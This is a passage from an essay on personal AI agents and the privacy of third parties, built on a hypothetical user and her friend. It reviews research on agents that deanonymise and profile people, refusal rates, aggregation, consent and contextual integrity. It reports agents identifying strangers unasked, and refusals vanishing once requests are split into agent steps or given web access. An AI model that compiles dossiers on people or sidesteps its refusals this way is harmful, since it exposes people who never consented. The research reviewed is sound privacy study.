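Misidentification can affect people with no connection to the request. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. If an assistant made the same mistake with Ben's partner, information about a stranger with a similar career could end up in Ana's notes.

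An agent may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during ordinary tasks, and did so more often when explicitly asked to. Using film ratings that Netflix had released without names, their agents recovered 79% of identities from very little information, compared with 56% for an older matching method.

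### Photographs and refusals

The *Profiling for Pennies* agent did fairly well at finding photos of people whose names were known, which is a different task from naming a stranger in a photo. Up to 83% of the photos it returned for the academics, and 60% for the volunteers, were genuine and showed the right person. According to *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on neglected privacy risks, models can also already infer precise locations from seemingly anonymous photos.

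Commercial models seem most likely to refuse when asked to identify someone from a photograph. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that search with both text and images, reports that GPT-5 declined to say who was in a photograph even when the person was a public figure whom anyone could look up. Because the benchmarks counted a refusal as a wrong answer, GPT-5 scored below two much smaller open models on some of them. Refusing is therefore a policy of the model's developer, and a user who wants a name can use a model without that policy. The tests were not designed to study refusals, so they do not show how consistently GPT-5 declines.

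Models refused requests to research a person by name less often. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests without web access, and GPT-4o refused 10%. With web search, neither refused any. Gemini refused every request in its deep-research mode, but the same model refused only 3% when it ran inside the researchers' own agent, probably because no single step there looked like a request for a dossier. GPT-4o refused 30% in that agent.

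Wen and Li explicitly told models not to identify anyone, using 143 interviews in which at least one model had previously identified the person. The instruction cut correct identifications from 75% to 22% on average, with large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never gave the right name, but the name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Across all the models, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person in some detail, often including their job and employer. Withholding the name may be enough for a chatbot that forgets the conversation, but an agent with memory could save what it found even if it didn't tell the user.

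### When public facts add up to something private

Although the material in these experiments was public, collecting it can still do harm, because separate facts can reveal more together than each does alone. This is known as aggregation. A running club publishes its Tuesday results so that members can compare times, and an employer lists its staff so that clients know whom to call. A stranger learns little from either page alone, but together with a few others, they could show where a woman is likely to be on most days of the week. Aggregation can also expose small facts that help someone get into an account. Mireshghallah and Li had ChatGPT's deep-research tool look for the name of a person's cat, and the tool found it. Some websites accept a pet's name as proof of identity when someone has forgotten a password.

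A related idea is practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is public but hard to gather. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court allowed the FBI to withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though much of the information in such records was publicly available somewhere. The court saw a great difference between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. An agent that produces such a summary in minutes for under $3 removes most of the effort that the protection depended on.

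The standard reply is that anyone may use public information. Ana could read all those pages herself without wronging anybody, and it would be odd if an innocent act became wrong because software does it faster. People also have good reasons to look each other up, for instance before renting a room from someone or going on a first date. A general rule against compiling true, published facts would also restrict journalists and biographers.

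This reply is convincing when someone looks up a particular fact for a particular reason, but less so for an open-ended file. Three-quarters of the volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* discovered information about themselves that others had put online without their consent, and all of them said that such information was beyond their control. It is hard to argue that they had released it to the world. The agent had to infer the most sensitive findings, such as the location of the family home, so those were not public in any ordinary sense either. Ana's agent can also add what Ben has told her in private, and the file then contains more than public facts.

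Still, the change is easy to exaggerate. Human experts needed only 18 minutes to find 15 facts about each academic, so those people were already easy to research. The difference is greater for someone whose information is sparse and scattered, and whom nobody would have spent 18 minutes researching.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 60 people, about half of them academics, to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to learn various things about them. Respondents objected most to conclusions assembled from several sources, less to conclusions from a single text, and least to plainly stated facts. But they disagreed about whether investigating public information invades privacy, with answers ranging from not at all to severe. People seem surer that they dislike the resulting profile than that it was wrong to read the pages behind it. They might also judge a curious friend more leniently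 than a stranger.

### How people judge inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that generated inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to judge 215 of them. The participants reacted more often with curiosity and interest than with distress, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were correct, but the participant wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants were generally comfortable with the company behind the chatbot using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

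The PRIVA-SEE participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate conclusion bothered them, it was usually because the subject was sensitive. Taking part made them less willing to give apps access to their data, especially their photos.

All of these people were judging conclusions about themselves or their own circle, drawn from data they had handed over, and they could see and dispute the results. Ben can't see or dispute what is inferred about him, and he gets nothing in return, whereas a ChatGPT user may get better answers. One PRIVA-SEE participant did speak up for people in his position. The app had inferred a connection to addiction recovery, and the participant did not want it to be obvious which of their acquaintances were in recovery if those people were not comfortable with that. Neither study collected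 the acquaintances' own views. They might well have minded a friend reading the conclusions more than a company's software drawing them.

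## Whether a user's consent can cover other people

Meta defends the pages that Muse keeps on other people by saying that its users choose what to share. Ana did choose to connect her mailbox, but Ben wrote half of their correspondence, and it is not obvious that she can decide what happens to his half. The problem is older than AI agents, and researchers have studied it since 2013 as "interdependent privacy".

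### Privacy that depends on other people

The term "interdependent privacy" comes from Biczók and Chia's *Interdependent Privacy* (2013), a study of Facebook apps. At the time, a person who installed an app could give its developer access to their friends' data. Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin (2019), in *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy*, use the term for any situation in which some people's actions affect the privacy of others. Their simplest example is Benjamin Mako Hill's email. He ran his own mail server for 15 years, then realised that most of his email was available to Google anyway because his contacts used Gmail.

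*Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*, by Humbert and Huguenin, describes several ways one person can disclose information about another. Some data are about several people at once, such as a group photo. Data about one person can also reveal something about another because the two are related or alike, so a woman who publishes her genome discloses part of her brother's. And people pass on what others have told them in confidence. An agent with access to Ana's accounts can expose Ben in all of these ways. It reads his emails to her, it can work out from her booking for two where he spent a weekend, and it has the message in which he confided in her about his bad winter.

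Interdependent privacy differs from a data breach, which requires an intruder or a fault. Ben's emails reach Ana's agent with every system working as intended and every permission in order. Interdependent privacy also differs from a user's own privacy. The Associated Press reported that Muse gave a stranger Matt Robb's home address. In that case, both the address and the permission that allowed the disclosure were Robb's. If Muse had given out the address of a friend he was staying with, the permission would still have been Robb's, but the stranger would have turned up at the friend's door. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* applies the idea to consent.

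*Your Data Is My Data*, by Kamleitner and Mitchell, distinguishes a sharer, an "other" and a recipient. Here Ana is the sharer, Ben is the other and the provider is the recipient. One sharer can affect many other people. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on more than 71 million people through the 270,000 who installed a personality quiz on Facebook, about 263 people for each installation.

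On their account, Ana protects Ben only if she realises that she is passing something on, then recognises that he has rights in it, and then respects those rights. Realising is harder with data than with objects because copying a mailbox, unlike lending a book, leaves the owner with everything she had before. Recognising Ben's rights is harder when an app asks for "your" contacts, because the wording draws Ana's attention to her own rights and away from everyone else's. To respect his rights, she can hold the material back, ask him, or remove what identifies him, but she may see little reason to if everyone she knows has clicked "accept".

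Kamleitner and Mitchell derived these steps from cases they collected over a year from the media, online forums and conversations, so they can't show how often each step fails. They still draw a persuasive contrast. A woman might well refuse if a stranger in the street asked for her mother's contact details, yet she gives a weather app her whole contact list. With an agent, the transfer also continues, because the agent receives Ben's next email and nothing reminds Ana that it does.

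### What people do with their address books

Someone might still argue that the user's consent is a reasonable stand-in for the other person's, because Ana likes Ben, knows what he is sensitive about and presumably would not share anything that could hurt him. *Addressing the Address Books’ (Interdependent) Privacy Issues* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues, 2025) studied how people treat their contacts' data in a simpler setting, the online address book.

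Their first survey questioned 463 people in Germany and the Netherlands who managed their contacts with Apple or Google. For some questions, about half answered as the owner of an address book and the rest as a person listed in someone else's. Some 81% agreed that the company could technically read the entries, and 63% found it very or extremely concerning for an entry to include a home address. Yet 90.5% had at least one phone app with access to their contacts, and a third of those had ten or more such apps. Support for giving listed people the right to block, delete, see or correct what others store about them ranged from 41% to 48%, depending on the right.

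The second survey tested whether payment affected people's willingness to grant access to their contacts. Its 459 participants were Google Contacts users in the United States. They could let the researchers' software read their contacts, answer questions about them by hand, or withdraw. Successive groups could earn a bonus of $0, $1, $2 or $5 for granting access. Without a bonus, 11% granted access and finished the survey with usable data. A $1 bonus doubled this to 22%, and larger bonuses did not raise it above 25%. The 118 people who granted access had a median of 69 contacts and a mean of 159.

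On a standard questionnaire about how much people value the privacy of others, those who granted access scored about the same as those who answered by hand. The two groups differed in how much they cared about their own privacy, with averages of 5.6 and 6.2 out of 7. People seem to have decided with themselves in mind. One woman who granted access said she had no "secret contacts". But some participants refused because the people listed had not agreed, and most of those who withdrew were uncomfortable sharing information about their contacts.

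These prices may overstate people's indifference. The researchers worked at universities, promised to keep only statistics such as the share of entries with a birthday, and offered a quicker survey to anyone who granted access. A phone number is also much less personal than a long message about a bad winter. But the consent form mentioned privacy, which may have made participants more careful than usual. An older study by Pu and Grossklags also found low valuations, with Facebook users estimated to value a friend's data at less than one cent when an app needed it and less than three cents when it did not, according to Penn State. Ana's consent is therefore weak evidence that anyone has considered Ben's interests.

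### The argument from consent

Before Muse existed, Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who later criticised its inferences, had objected to relying on such consent. Even if a user is well informed and genuinely agrees, she told WIRED for *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here* (2025), "the people with whom you interact might not be consenting". She said that if she calls someone whose agent can read their contacts, email and calendar, the system also has access to her data, which she does not want. After Muse's launch, The Verge's *Friends don’t let friends feed their data to AI agents* (2026) made the same complaint on behalf of Muse users' friends.

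Applied to Ben's page, the argument has three premises:

1. The record concerns Ben.
2. Only Ben can waive Ben's claim.
3. Ana's permission is not Ben's.

Ana's consent therefore does not show that Ben has no complaint. The record might still be acceptable for some other reason, such as its triviality or its usefulness to Ana, just as European law gives companies grounds other than consent for processing data.

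In the record, Ben's address and job are plainly about him, but the quarrel over money is as much a part of Ana's life as of his. The note about the operation concerns his mother more than either of them. This makes the problem of consent worse, because even if Ana asked Ben and he said yes, nobody would have asked his mother.

Whether only Ben can waive his claim depends on what the claim covers. He can't demand that Ana forget his address, since he gave it to her so that she would know it. He can more plausibly claim that she should not pass on what he told her in confidence, or have it compiled for purposes he would not expect. People recognise a similar claim offline. Kamleitner and Mitchell count it as an infringement when someone drunkenly lets slip a friend's leukaemia diagnosis. If Ben has such a claim, other people can waive it only in special cases. A parent can decide for a small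 child, and Ben might give Ana authority himself, for instance by asking her to organise his birthday party.

Ana's permission does not count as Ben's, but Ben may have given his own implicitly. Someone who writes to a Gmail address can expect Google to store the message and filter it for spam. As agents become common, people may also expect software to read their emails and take notes. Most of Ben's nine years of messages predate such agents, so he cannot have accepted this by sending them. His future messages are a harder case because he may expect an agent to read them. But people can expect something without agreeing to it, just as a tenant can know that her landlord reads the postcards in the hall without having invited him to.

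### Shared memories and gossip

Much of this material is Ana's too. She received the letters and went on the walking holiday, and a rule that let Ben veto every use of the material would give him control over her past. Humbert and Huguenin describe a theory called communication privacy management, in which Ana becomes a co-owner of anything Ben tells her, and the two share rules, often unspoken, about who else may learn it. On this view, Ana can reread Ben's letters and act on them without asking him, but whether she can tell someone new depends on those rules.

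Much then depends on whether the agent counts as a new recipient of the information. If only Ana could read what the agent stored, it would be much like a notebook, and the encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised would be closer to that. If the provider can read the contents or use them to improve its products, Ana has given a company access to what Ben told her.

People have also always gossiped. Few people would think Ana needs Ben's permission to tell her sister that he seems better, and gossip is partly how friends find out that someone needs help. An agent differs from a gossiping friend in four main ways: its records are permanent, they can be searched, it can draw inferences from them, and a company holds them. Each difference, taken alone, looks less important than it does at first.

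Ana's memory of Ben's winter will fade, while an agent can retrieve the entry in ten years, although letters last too. She can already search her mailbox if she thinks to, but an agent may bring up the winter while she is writing a dinner invitation. Friends draw conclusions about each other all the time, and Ana's may well be better than her agent's. However, she relies on what she noticed, while the agent can use every message, including those she skimmed. Her email company already had Ben's messages, but not necessarily an account of his character compiled from them.

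The differences matter more in combination. Ana is unlikely to do much harm with a revealing letter that nobody looks for or a shrewd guess that she soon forgets, but an agent can store both and retrieve them together on request. Gossiping also carries a risk for Ana, because Ben may find out and stop confiding in her, whereas he is unlikely to find out about an entry in her agent's memory. The comparison with gossip is therefore a fairly good defence of storing a reminder about an operation, but a poor defence of keeping a permanent page about how Ben behaves under strain.

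Another objection is that Ben chose to tell Ana. By confiding in her, he accepted the risk that she might be indiscreet, but he did not agree to let her agent profile him. Similarly, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem has not chosen to tell the doctor's brother-in-law. Ben's choice also covers only what he said himself, not what mutual friends wrote about him or what the agent inferred. His new partner may have told Ana nothing at all.

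### Asking everyone

If Ana needed permission from everyone in her mailbox, she could hardly use the agent. If she had 69 contacts, the median in the American survey, and each request took two minutes, asking them all would take more than two hours, and she would then have to ask each new person who wrote to her. She might not know who some of her contacts were. In an earlier study that Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite, participants did not recognise the names of 29% of the contacts on their phones. Kamleitner and Mitchell also doubt that individuals can handle this responsibility, and favour arrangements that move responsibility for privacy away from consumers.

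Where Ben has a real claim, his consent is still needed even if it is hard to get. But most people would think it absurd for Ana to ask before having software summarise his last three emails. Uses like that have to be justified by something other than his consent, and the theory of contextual integrity treats consent as only one of the conditions under which information may properly flow.

Software could handle some of the consent requests. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* (2026), a set of proposals from a digital rights group, would let any participant bar AI agents from a private conversation and would bar them from private chats by default. Agents would also need everyone's consent before sending chat data to a company's servers. Ana wouldn't have to ask each person herself, but every member of a group would have a veto. Even if agents were allowed until somebody objected, and each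 member of a 20-person group independently had a 5% chance of objecting, about 64% of such groups would exclude them (1 − 0.95^20). A veto might suit a support group, but it seems excessive for a chat about a school cake sale.

Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues suggest a more selective control for address books. Ben would enter a one-time code to prove that a phone number or email address was his, then list the details he did not want the provider to process. He could block his birthday and allow his job title, for example, without Ana having to do anything. This works because an address book has a labelled field for each detail. A mailbox has no such fields, so an agent would have to judge which sentences Ben's instruction covered. Ben would also have to know which companies to contact, and give them his phone number or email address to make the request.

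### Why staying away does not protect Ben

Ben can refuse to use an agent himself, but this does little to keep him out of other people's. Suppose that 3% of people use one and that Ben has 150 contacts who are a random sample of the population. Each contact has a 97% chance of not using an agent, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.97^150 ≈ 0.99

or about 99%. On average, Ben would have four or five contacts with agents. The assumed 3% is not far from current use. The 10 million people who set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half are between 2% and 3% of the population of the United States and Canada. Weekly use a few weeks after the launch was nearer 1%, which would still give a chance of 78%.

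Real networks cluster, however, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. In an extreme case, Ben's contacts might form ten circles of 15 people, with either everyone or nobody in each circle using an agent. The chance that he knows any user is then only 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, but if he knows one, he knows at least 15. The average number of users he knows is unchanged. Actual networks lie between this case and independent adoption, so 99% is too high as an estimate for everyone, and people with many early adopters among their friends are much more exposed.

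Small facts can accumulate with a provider in the same way. In the American survey, an average of 3.6% of the entries in a person's address book included a birthday. But if 50 people list Ben with the same provider, and each independently has a 3.6% chance of including his birthday, the chance that the provider has it is 1 − 0.964^50, or about 84% (Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues give 86%). The separation between Muse users' data should prevent their agents from pooling facts this way.

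Ana's restraint has limited value for the same reason. If four of Ben's other friends have agents, those agents can record his address and job even if she leaves her mailbox unconnected. But if he told only Ana about his winter, whether that information reaches an agent depends largely on her.

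## Contextual integrity as a test of information flows

Most of what Ana's agent does with Ben's emails cannot be judged by consent, so it needs another test. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech, argues that the test should be whether information flows as people expect in the relevant part of life. She set out this theory, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article about surveillance in public places, and then in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010).

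Contextual integrity began with the question of why people who don't mind other shoppers seeing into their trolleys often mind a company recording what is in every trolley. Theories that sort information into public and private have trouble explaining this, because other shoppers can already see what the company records. Nissenbaum argues that people object because the company is a different recipient and gets the information on different terms.

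### Flows, norms and the two stages

A flow is the passage of information from one party to another. It takes place in a context, an area of social life such as healthcare, education or friendship, which has its own roles, activities, purposes and norms about information. Many of these norms are unwritten. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) gives examples. People feel let down when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage, and colleagues do not ask each other about their salaries. But landlords expect tenants to disclose their finances, and a tenant who does so loses no privacy, because that flow is appropriate.

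To describe a flow fully, an analyst has to specify five parameters:

- the subject, the person whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or an address
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it flows, such as in confidence, with consent, by sale or because a law requires it

Changing one or two of these parameters can change whether a flow is appropriate. In an example from Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. Only the recipient and the transmission principle differ. Transmission principles are easier to overlook than the other parameters. For example, people can see a passer-by looking at them, but cannot see who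 is watching footage from a street camera. Defenders of street cameras overlook this difference when they point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

The test has two stages. The analyst first compares the flow that a new practice creates with the norms of its context. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish three results. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, that counts against the practice but is not yet enough to reject it. If no norm covers the flow, there is a gap, which they call a lacuna. The analyst takes breaches and lacunae to the second stage.

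The analyst first weighs the interests of everyone affected, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context. Arguments about medical confidentiality usually set patients' interests against those of employers or advertisers. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their health and other people's, so confidentiality also serves the purposes of medicine. Those purposes can also favor disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to health officials.

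For Ana and Ben, the context is friendship, whose purposes presumably include trust and mutual support. If people come to think that their friends' software stores whatever they write, they may confide less, which would hurt both Ana and Ben. This is only a prediction, and people may not care.

### Secrecy, control and appropriate flow

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper from Oxford, compares contextual integrity with two older families of theory. Access theories, which are close to the idea of privacy as secrecy, hold that a person loses privacy whenever someone else acquires information about him. On that view, Ben gave up some privacy by telling Ana about his bad winter, even though he wanted her to know. Nissenbaum thinks this definition weakens the case for privacy, because if every flow of information is a loss, people will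 constantly have to trade privacy against things they need.

According to control theories, privacy is a person's control over who gets their information. These theories explain why consent matters, but not why Ana may have three emails summarised without asking Ben. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many, necessary for some flows and irrelevant to others.

Register and colleagues see no need to choose between the theories, since each describes something people value. That seems right about Ben, who could dislike having no say over his page even if none of the information flows on it broke a norm. But only contextual integrity can distinguish Ana's three requests.

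### Ana's three requests

The table treats the agent as Ana's tool, so she is the only recipient.

| | Summarise my last exchanges with Ben | Remind me to ask about his mother's operation | Find out everything you can about Ben's new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ben, and anyone he mentions | Ben's mother | The partner |
| Sender | Ben, and others in group threads | Ben | Ben, mutual friends and the owners of many websites |
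| Recipient | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Information type | Recent news and plans | The fact and date of an operation | No limit |
| Transmission principle | Written to a friend, who will read it and reply | Told to a friend, who may show concern but should be discreet | Mentioned in passing, or published for clients, club members or colleagues |
| First stage | Conforms | Conforms | Breach or lacuna |

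The summary gives Ana only what she has already received. The reminder is about Ben's mother, who told Ana nothing, but the norms of friendship generally allow a son to say that his mother is going into hospital. The news is also partly about Ben, since he is dreading the day. A single "subject" doesn't describe such cases well, and *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, adds "secondary subjects" to the list.

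Ana's third request fails because "everything" is not an information type, so no norm could permit the request as worded. If she asked only whether the partner eats meat, the flow would conform to the norm, because hosts ordinarily find that out.

At the second stage, the broad search benefits Ana by giving her something to talk about at dinner, but it harms the partner, who no longer decides what Ana learns about her, or when. Register and colleagues find that control over how they present themselves helps people form relationships, so the search also works against the purposes of friendship. If Ana had a specific reason to think Ben was in danger, his safety could outweigh these harms, but it would justify looking only for evidence of the danger.

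### Changing one parameter at a time

Suppose the agent holds one fact, that Ben's mother has a hip operation on the 14th. When it reminds Ana, the flow conforms.

In a variant with a different recipient, Ana asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of her week, and the agent explains that she may leave early on the 14th because a friend's mother is having surgery. This is a clear breach with nothing to excuse it, because the colleague has no part in the friendship and "I may leave early" would have been enough.

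The transmission principle changes if Ben adds that his mother wants nobody else to know. The agent can still remind Ana, since Ben chose to tell her, but it should now leave the operation out of a message to a mutual friend, even though mentioning it might have been kind without Ben's request.

A change in the type of information is harder to judge. If the agent brings up the surgeon's report instead of the date, whether this is appropriate depends on how close Ana is to the family and why Ben forwarded the report. Close friends do discuss such things, but the agent may not know how close these friends are.

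The least clear case is the one in which the agent uses the operation to judge Ben. Ana is planning a walking holiday with him, and the agent tells her he is unreliable, based on the operation and the weekends he has cancelled. The subject has changed from the mother to Ben, and the information type from an event to a trait. But what seems wrong is that the agent used news Ben had shared with a friend against him.

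None of the five parameters covers how information is used. Nissenbaum says the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a parameter, partly because American privacy rules for health and financial information often refer to it. She says she is increasingly persuaded. Even with a sixth parameter, the verdict would remain uncertain. Considerate friends also take a friend's troubles into account when deciding how much to ask of him, and "don't count on Ben this month" might be tactful advice. The case would be much clearer if Ana were deciding whether to recommend Ben for a job, because information from a friendship would then affect his employment.

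### Tool, recipient or channel

All these verdicts assume that the agent is a tool, like a mail program. Researchers who measure leaks often make the same assumption. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure when an agent discloses a sensitive fact to someone who should not have it, and does not penalise reasoning that never reaches anyone. That is a sensible way to measure leaks, but it would not count a page on Ben that only Ana can open as a failure.

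Register and colleagues argue that agents may be a new kind of recipient, because the theory identifies actors by their roles and capacities, and an agent's differ from a person's. Their example is an AI psychotherapist. Patients may confide in a human therapist partly because she can empathise, so it departs from the norm if software receives the same words. Ben's message about his winter is similar, because he wrote it to someone who would care how he was and might have written something different to software that would store it.

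On a third view, the agent is a channel through which the company that provides it can receive what Ben wrote to a friend. The norms of friendship do not provide for such a recipient.

The right description depends on the product. A program that summarizes three emails on Ana's phone and keeps nothing is a tool. An agent that keeps a page on Ben, adds its own conclusions and can write to other people is more like a secretary, and people have long regarded secretaries as recipients with a duty of confidence. If the provider also has access, the analyst can assess that flow separately, since Ben's email to Ana may conform to the norms even if the copy that reaches the company does not. The encryption that Meta has promised for Muse would stop only the flow to the company.

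### If only a machine reads it

Some philosophers hold that a recording nobody watches takes away no privacy. Register and colleagues respond by distinguishing weak access, which is merely acquiring information, from strong access, which requires that a subject perceive or understand it. Strong access matters in itself because people care how others see them. Weak access matters for its consequences, as when a program uses personal data to turn down a mortgage application without human involvement.

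Register and colleagues think that agents may be capable of strong access relatively soon if it requires only grasping the meaning of information. They think this is less likely, though not impossible, if it requires conscious experience. An agent that can work out from Ben's emails why he avoids his manager already does much of what people call understanding, so agents may already be capable of strong access if grasping meaning is enough.

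Ben's privacy concern does not depend on the unsettled philosophical question about machine minds, because the page about him exists to be used. When the agent tells Ana that he goes quiet under strain, a person learns something about him through software, which Register and colleagues call indirect strong access. The question about machine minds matters only for material that the agent reads but never reveals or acts on.

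Machine reading can also protect people. Register and colleagues suggest that some patients would tell a program what they would never tell a human therapist, and that two people's agents could arrange a meeting without passing on sensitive details. If Ben had an agent, it could tell Ana's agent that the 14th would not work, without Ana hearing about the hospital.

### Is an inference a flow?

Suppose again that the agent has inferred a health condition from Ben's cancelled weekends, his tiredness and his Thursdays at a clinic. Nobody sent that conclusion to anyone, and each clue reached Ana properly. A provider could argue that if it may hold the clues, it may also draw conclusions from them.

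Nissenbaum repeats a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison that shows what is wrong with this. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Later, another guest says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that this guest is the murderer, though neither remark alone revealed it.

Nissenbaum argues that a conclusion drawn from data is a new type of information and needs its own assessment, whatever norms apply to the original data. Suppose people accept that Facebook may know a user's sexual orientation only if he posts it. The company would then need to justify inferring it from his friendships, just as it would need to justify buying it from a data broker. She compares this with fertiliser bombs, since the right to buy each ingredient does not include the right to make a bomb. Because of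 such bombs, the US government proposed in 2011 that buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate should have to register. Society may likewise sometimes restrict harmless-looking data because of what it can reveal.

When the agent tells Ana that Ben probably has the condition, it does create an information flow, with the agent as sender and a diagnosis as the information type. Friends usually let people announce their own diagnoses, so this flow breaches a norm. It would not be a breach for Ana to guess the same thing herself, but a friend who guesses is also expected to be tactful, and may wait for Ben to raise the subject.

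The case is less clear if the agent makes the inference, writes it to memory and tells no one, because whether information has flowed depends on the earlier question of what the agent is. On the tool view nothing has flowed yet, but on the other two views the information has already reached a recipient.

Nissenbaum also concedes that some data, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, mean too little for any norm to apply. The sending times of Ben's messages are similar. Few people have a view on whether Ana may know that he wrote at 4:10 a.m., but a month of such times suggests that he is not sleeping. An analyst who checks only the data going into the agent will find nothing to object to.

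### When no norm covers the case

In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum assessed the tracking of web searches by comparing the web with a library. Librarians keep borrowing records confidential, so she concluded that search companies should do the same with queries. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects that the web is also like a newspaper or the Yellow Pages, where openness is the rule, and that tracking would look much more acceptable by those comparisons. Prégent argues that norms get their authority from the context that shaped them, so an analyst cannot simply apply them to another. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, adds that his local library asked for his driving licence before giving his son a card, so the library comparison would also allow Google to demand a licence before each search.

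Ana's agent raises the same problem, because how we judge it depends on what we compare it to. If it is like a secretary, it may read her post but must be discreet. If it is like an address book, it raises few privacy questions. If it is like a private detective, even a modest search on Ben's partner looks sinister.

Nissenbaum has since accepted that many new practices have no good precedent, and says that the analyst can then describe the flow and go straight to the interests, values and purposes at stake. Prégent has three replies. An analyst who picks a lenient precedent will find no breach and so never consider those interests, values and purposes. The purposes of a context are also disputed, since one person may think that American healthcare exists to cure people and another may point to the market that structures it. And some technologies change a context's values so deeply that nobody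 can apply the test until new values have settled.

The first reply counts more against a careless or dishonest analyst than against one who treats doubtful cases as gaps in the existing norms. The second is fair, though it applies to most moral argument. The third would be serious if agents had changed what friendship is for, but that is hard to believe three months after Muse's launch. People still have firm views about betraying a confidence, but they have not yet settled whether storing one in a friend's software counts as betrayal.

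Norms also differ between cultures, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that most of her examples come from the contemporary United States. One family might tell all its neighbours about an operation the same day, while another keeps the news in the house. The theory allows for this because it ties norms to particular societies, but it doesn't settle which norm an agent should follow when Ana comes from the first kind of family and Ben from the second. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that contextual integrity tests a flow against a norm but does not determine what the norm should be. A personal agent's provider will usually make that choice when it writes the agent's instructions. The stricter norm seems the safer default, since Ana can share the news later but cannot take it back once it is shared.

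### What people say they expect

Researchers can also look for norms by asking people. They usually use a factorial vignette survey, in which participants rate short scenarios that differ in one or more parameters. The differences in ratings show which parameters matter. Nissenbaum reports that she and Kirsten Martin ran two large surveys of this kind and found that people respond to all five parameters. When a description left some out, people made different assumptions about them. People answering a poll about whether an AI system may "use your messages" will therefore interpret the question in different ways.

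*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) applied the method to chatbot data. Its vignettes tested four safeguards as transmission principles: anonymity, confidentiality, consent, and an exchange that gives the subject something in return. The results supported a contextual approach to chatbot privacy. The ChatGPT users Monteiro and colleagues interviewed also cared about who would receive the inferences.

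Three of those four safeguards do little for Ben. Nobody asks for his consent, he receives nothing in exchange, and he cannot be anonymous to an agent that files its notes by name. The fourth, confidentiality, depends on the agent and its provider.

Surveys are mainly useful for the first stage of the test. They can show that people dislike a practice, but the practice might still be justified once interests and purposes are weighed. Martin and Nissenbaum regard popular opinion as only one of the things that make an expectation of privacy legitimate. Answers also vary with age, gender and experience, so a norm drawn from a survey may be an average view that few people hold.

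### Settled norms and who gets to move them

Critics call the test conservative because it starts from existing norms. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, worries that the first stage would let through technologies that reinforce an existing injustice without breaching any norm. For example, if a controlling husband has always read his wife's letters and their circle thinks this is normal, an agent that summarises them for him breaches no norm.

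Nissenbaum accepts the charge in part. She gives settled norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually reflect a compromise between many interests, but she grants that critics may call this naive, since powerful people have often shaped the compromise. She hopes the second stage will expose bad norms as well as bad practices. However, if a flow conforms to existing norms, the analysis ends at the first stage, before the norms themselves are examined. An analyst could avoid this by going on to the second stage whenever the subject has had no say in the norm, which would cover the wife and often Ben.

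Diamantis, a law professor, thinks that the greater danger is slow change. He imagines judges applying contextual integrity in disputes between companies and individuals. A company that changes its practices in small steps never departs far from what people have come to expect, so no single step looks like a breach. Mistakes also accumulate in one direction. When a court wrongly allows a practice, people get used to it and the norm moves. When a court forbids one, the company can return with a slightly different version. If courts stop each version four times in five, and the company tries five versions whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

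1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

or about two in three.

Diamantis does not claim that rival theories would do better, and he writes about courts, which have not yet adopted contextual integrity as the rule. But his account of drift fits personal agents well. If most people's friends have a personal agent in five years, Ben will expect software to read his emails, and the norm that now counts against keeping a page on him will have weakened, though nobody argued that it should. An analyst can guard against this by judging agents by the norms that existed before they launched.

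One remedy Diamantis considers is to commit the theory to the viewpoint of one party, whether subject, sender or recipient. He notes that the theory's advocates seem most concerned about consumers, who are usually the subject or the sender. With a personal agent, however, the consumer is Ana and the subject is often Ben, so a rule favouring consumers would favour the person who wants the page over the person it describes.

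## The household exemption in European data protection law

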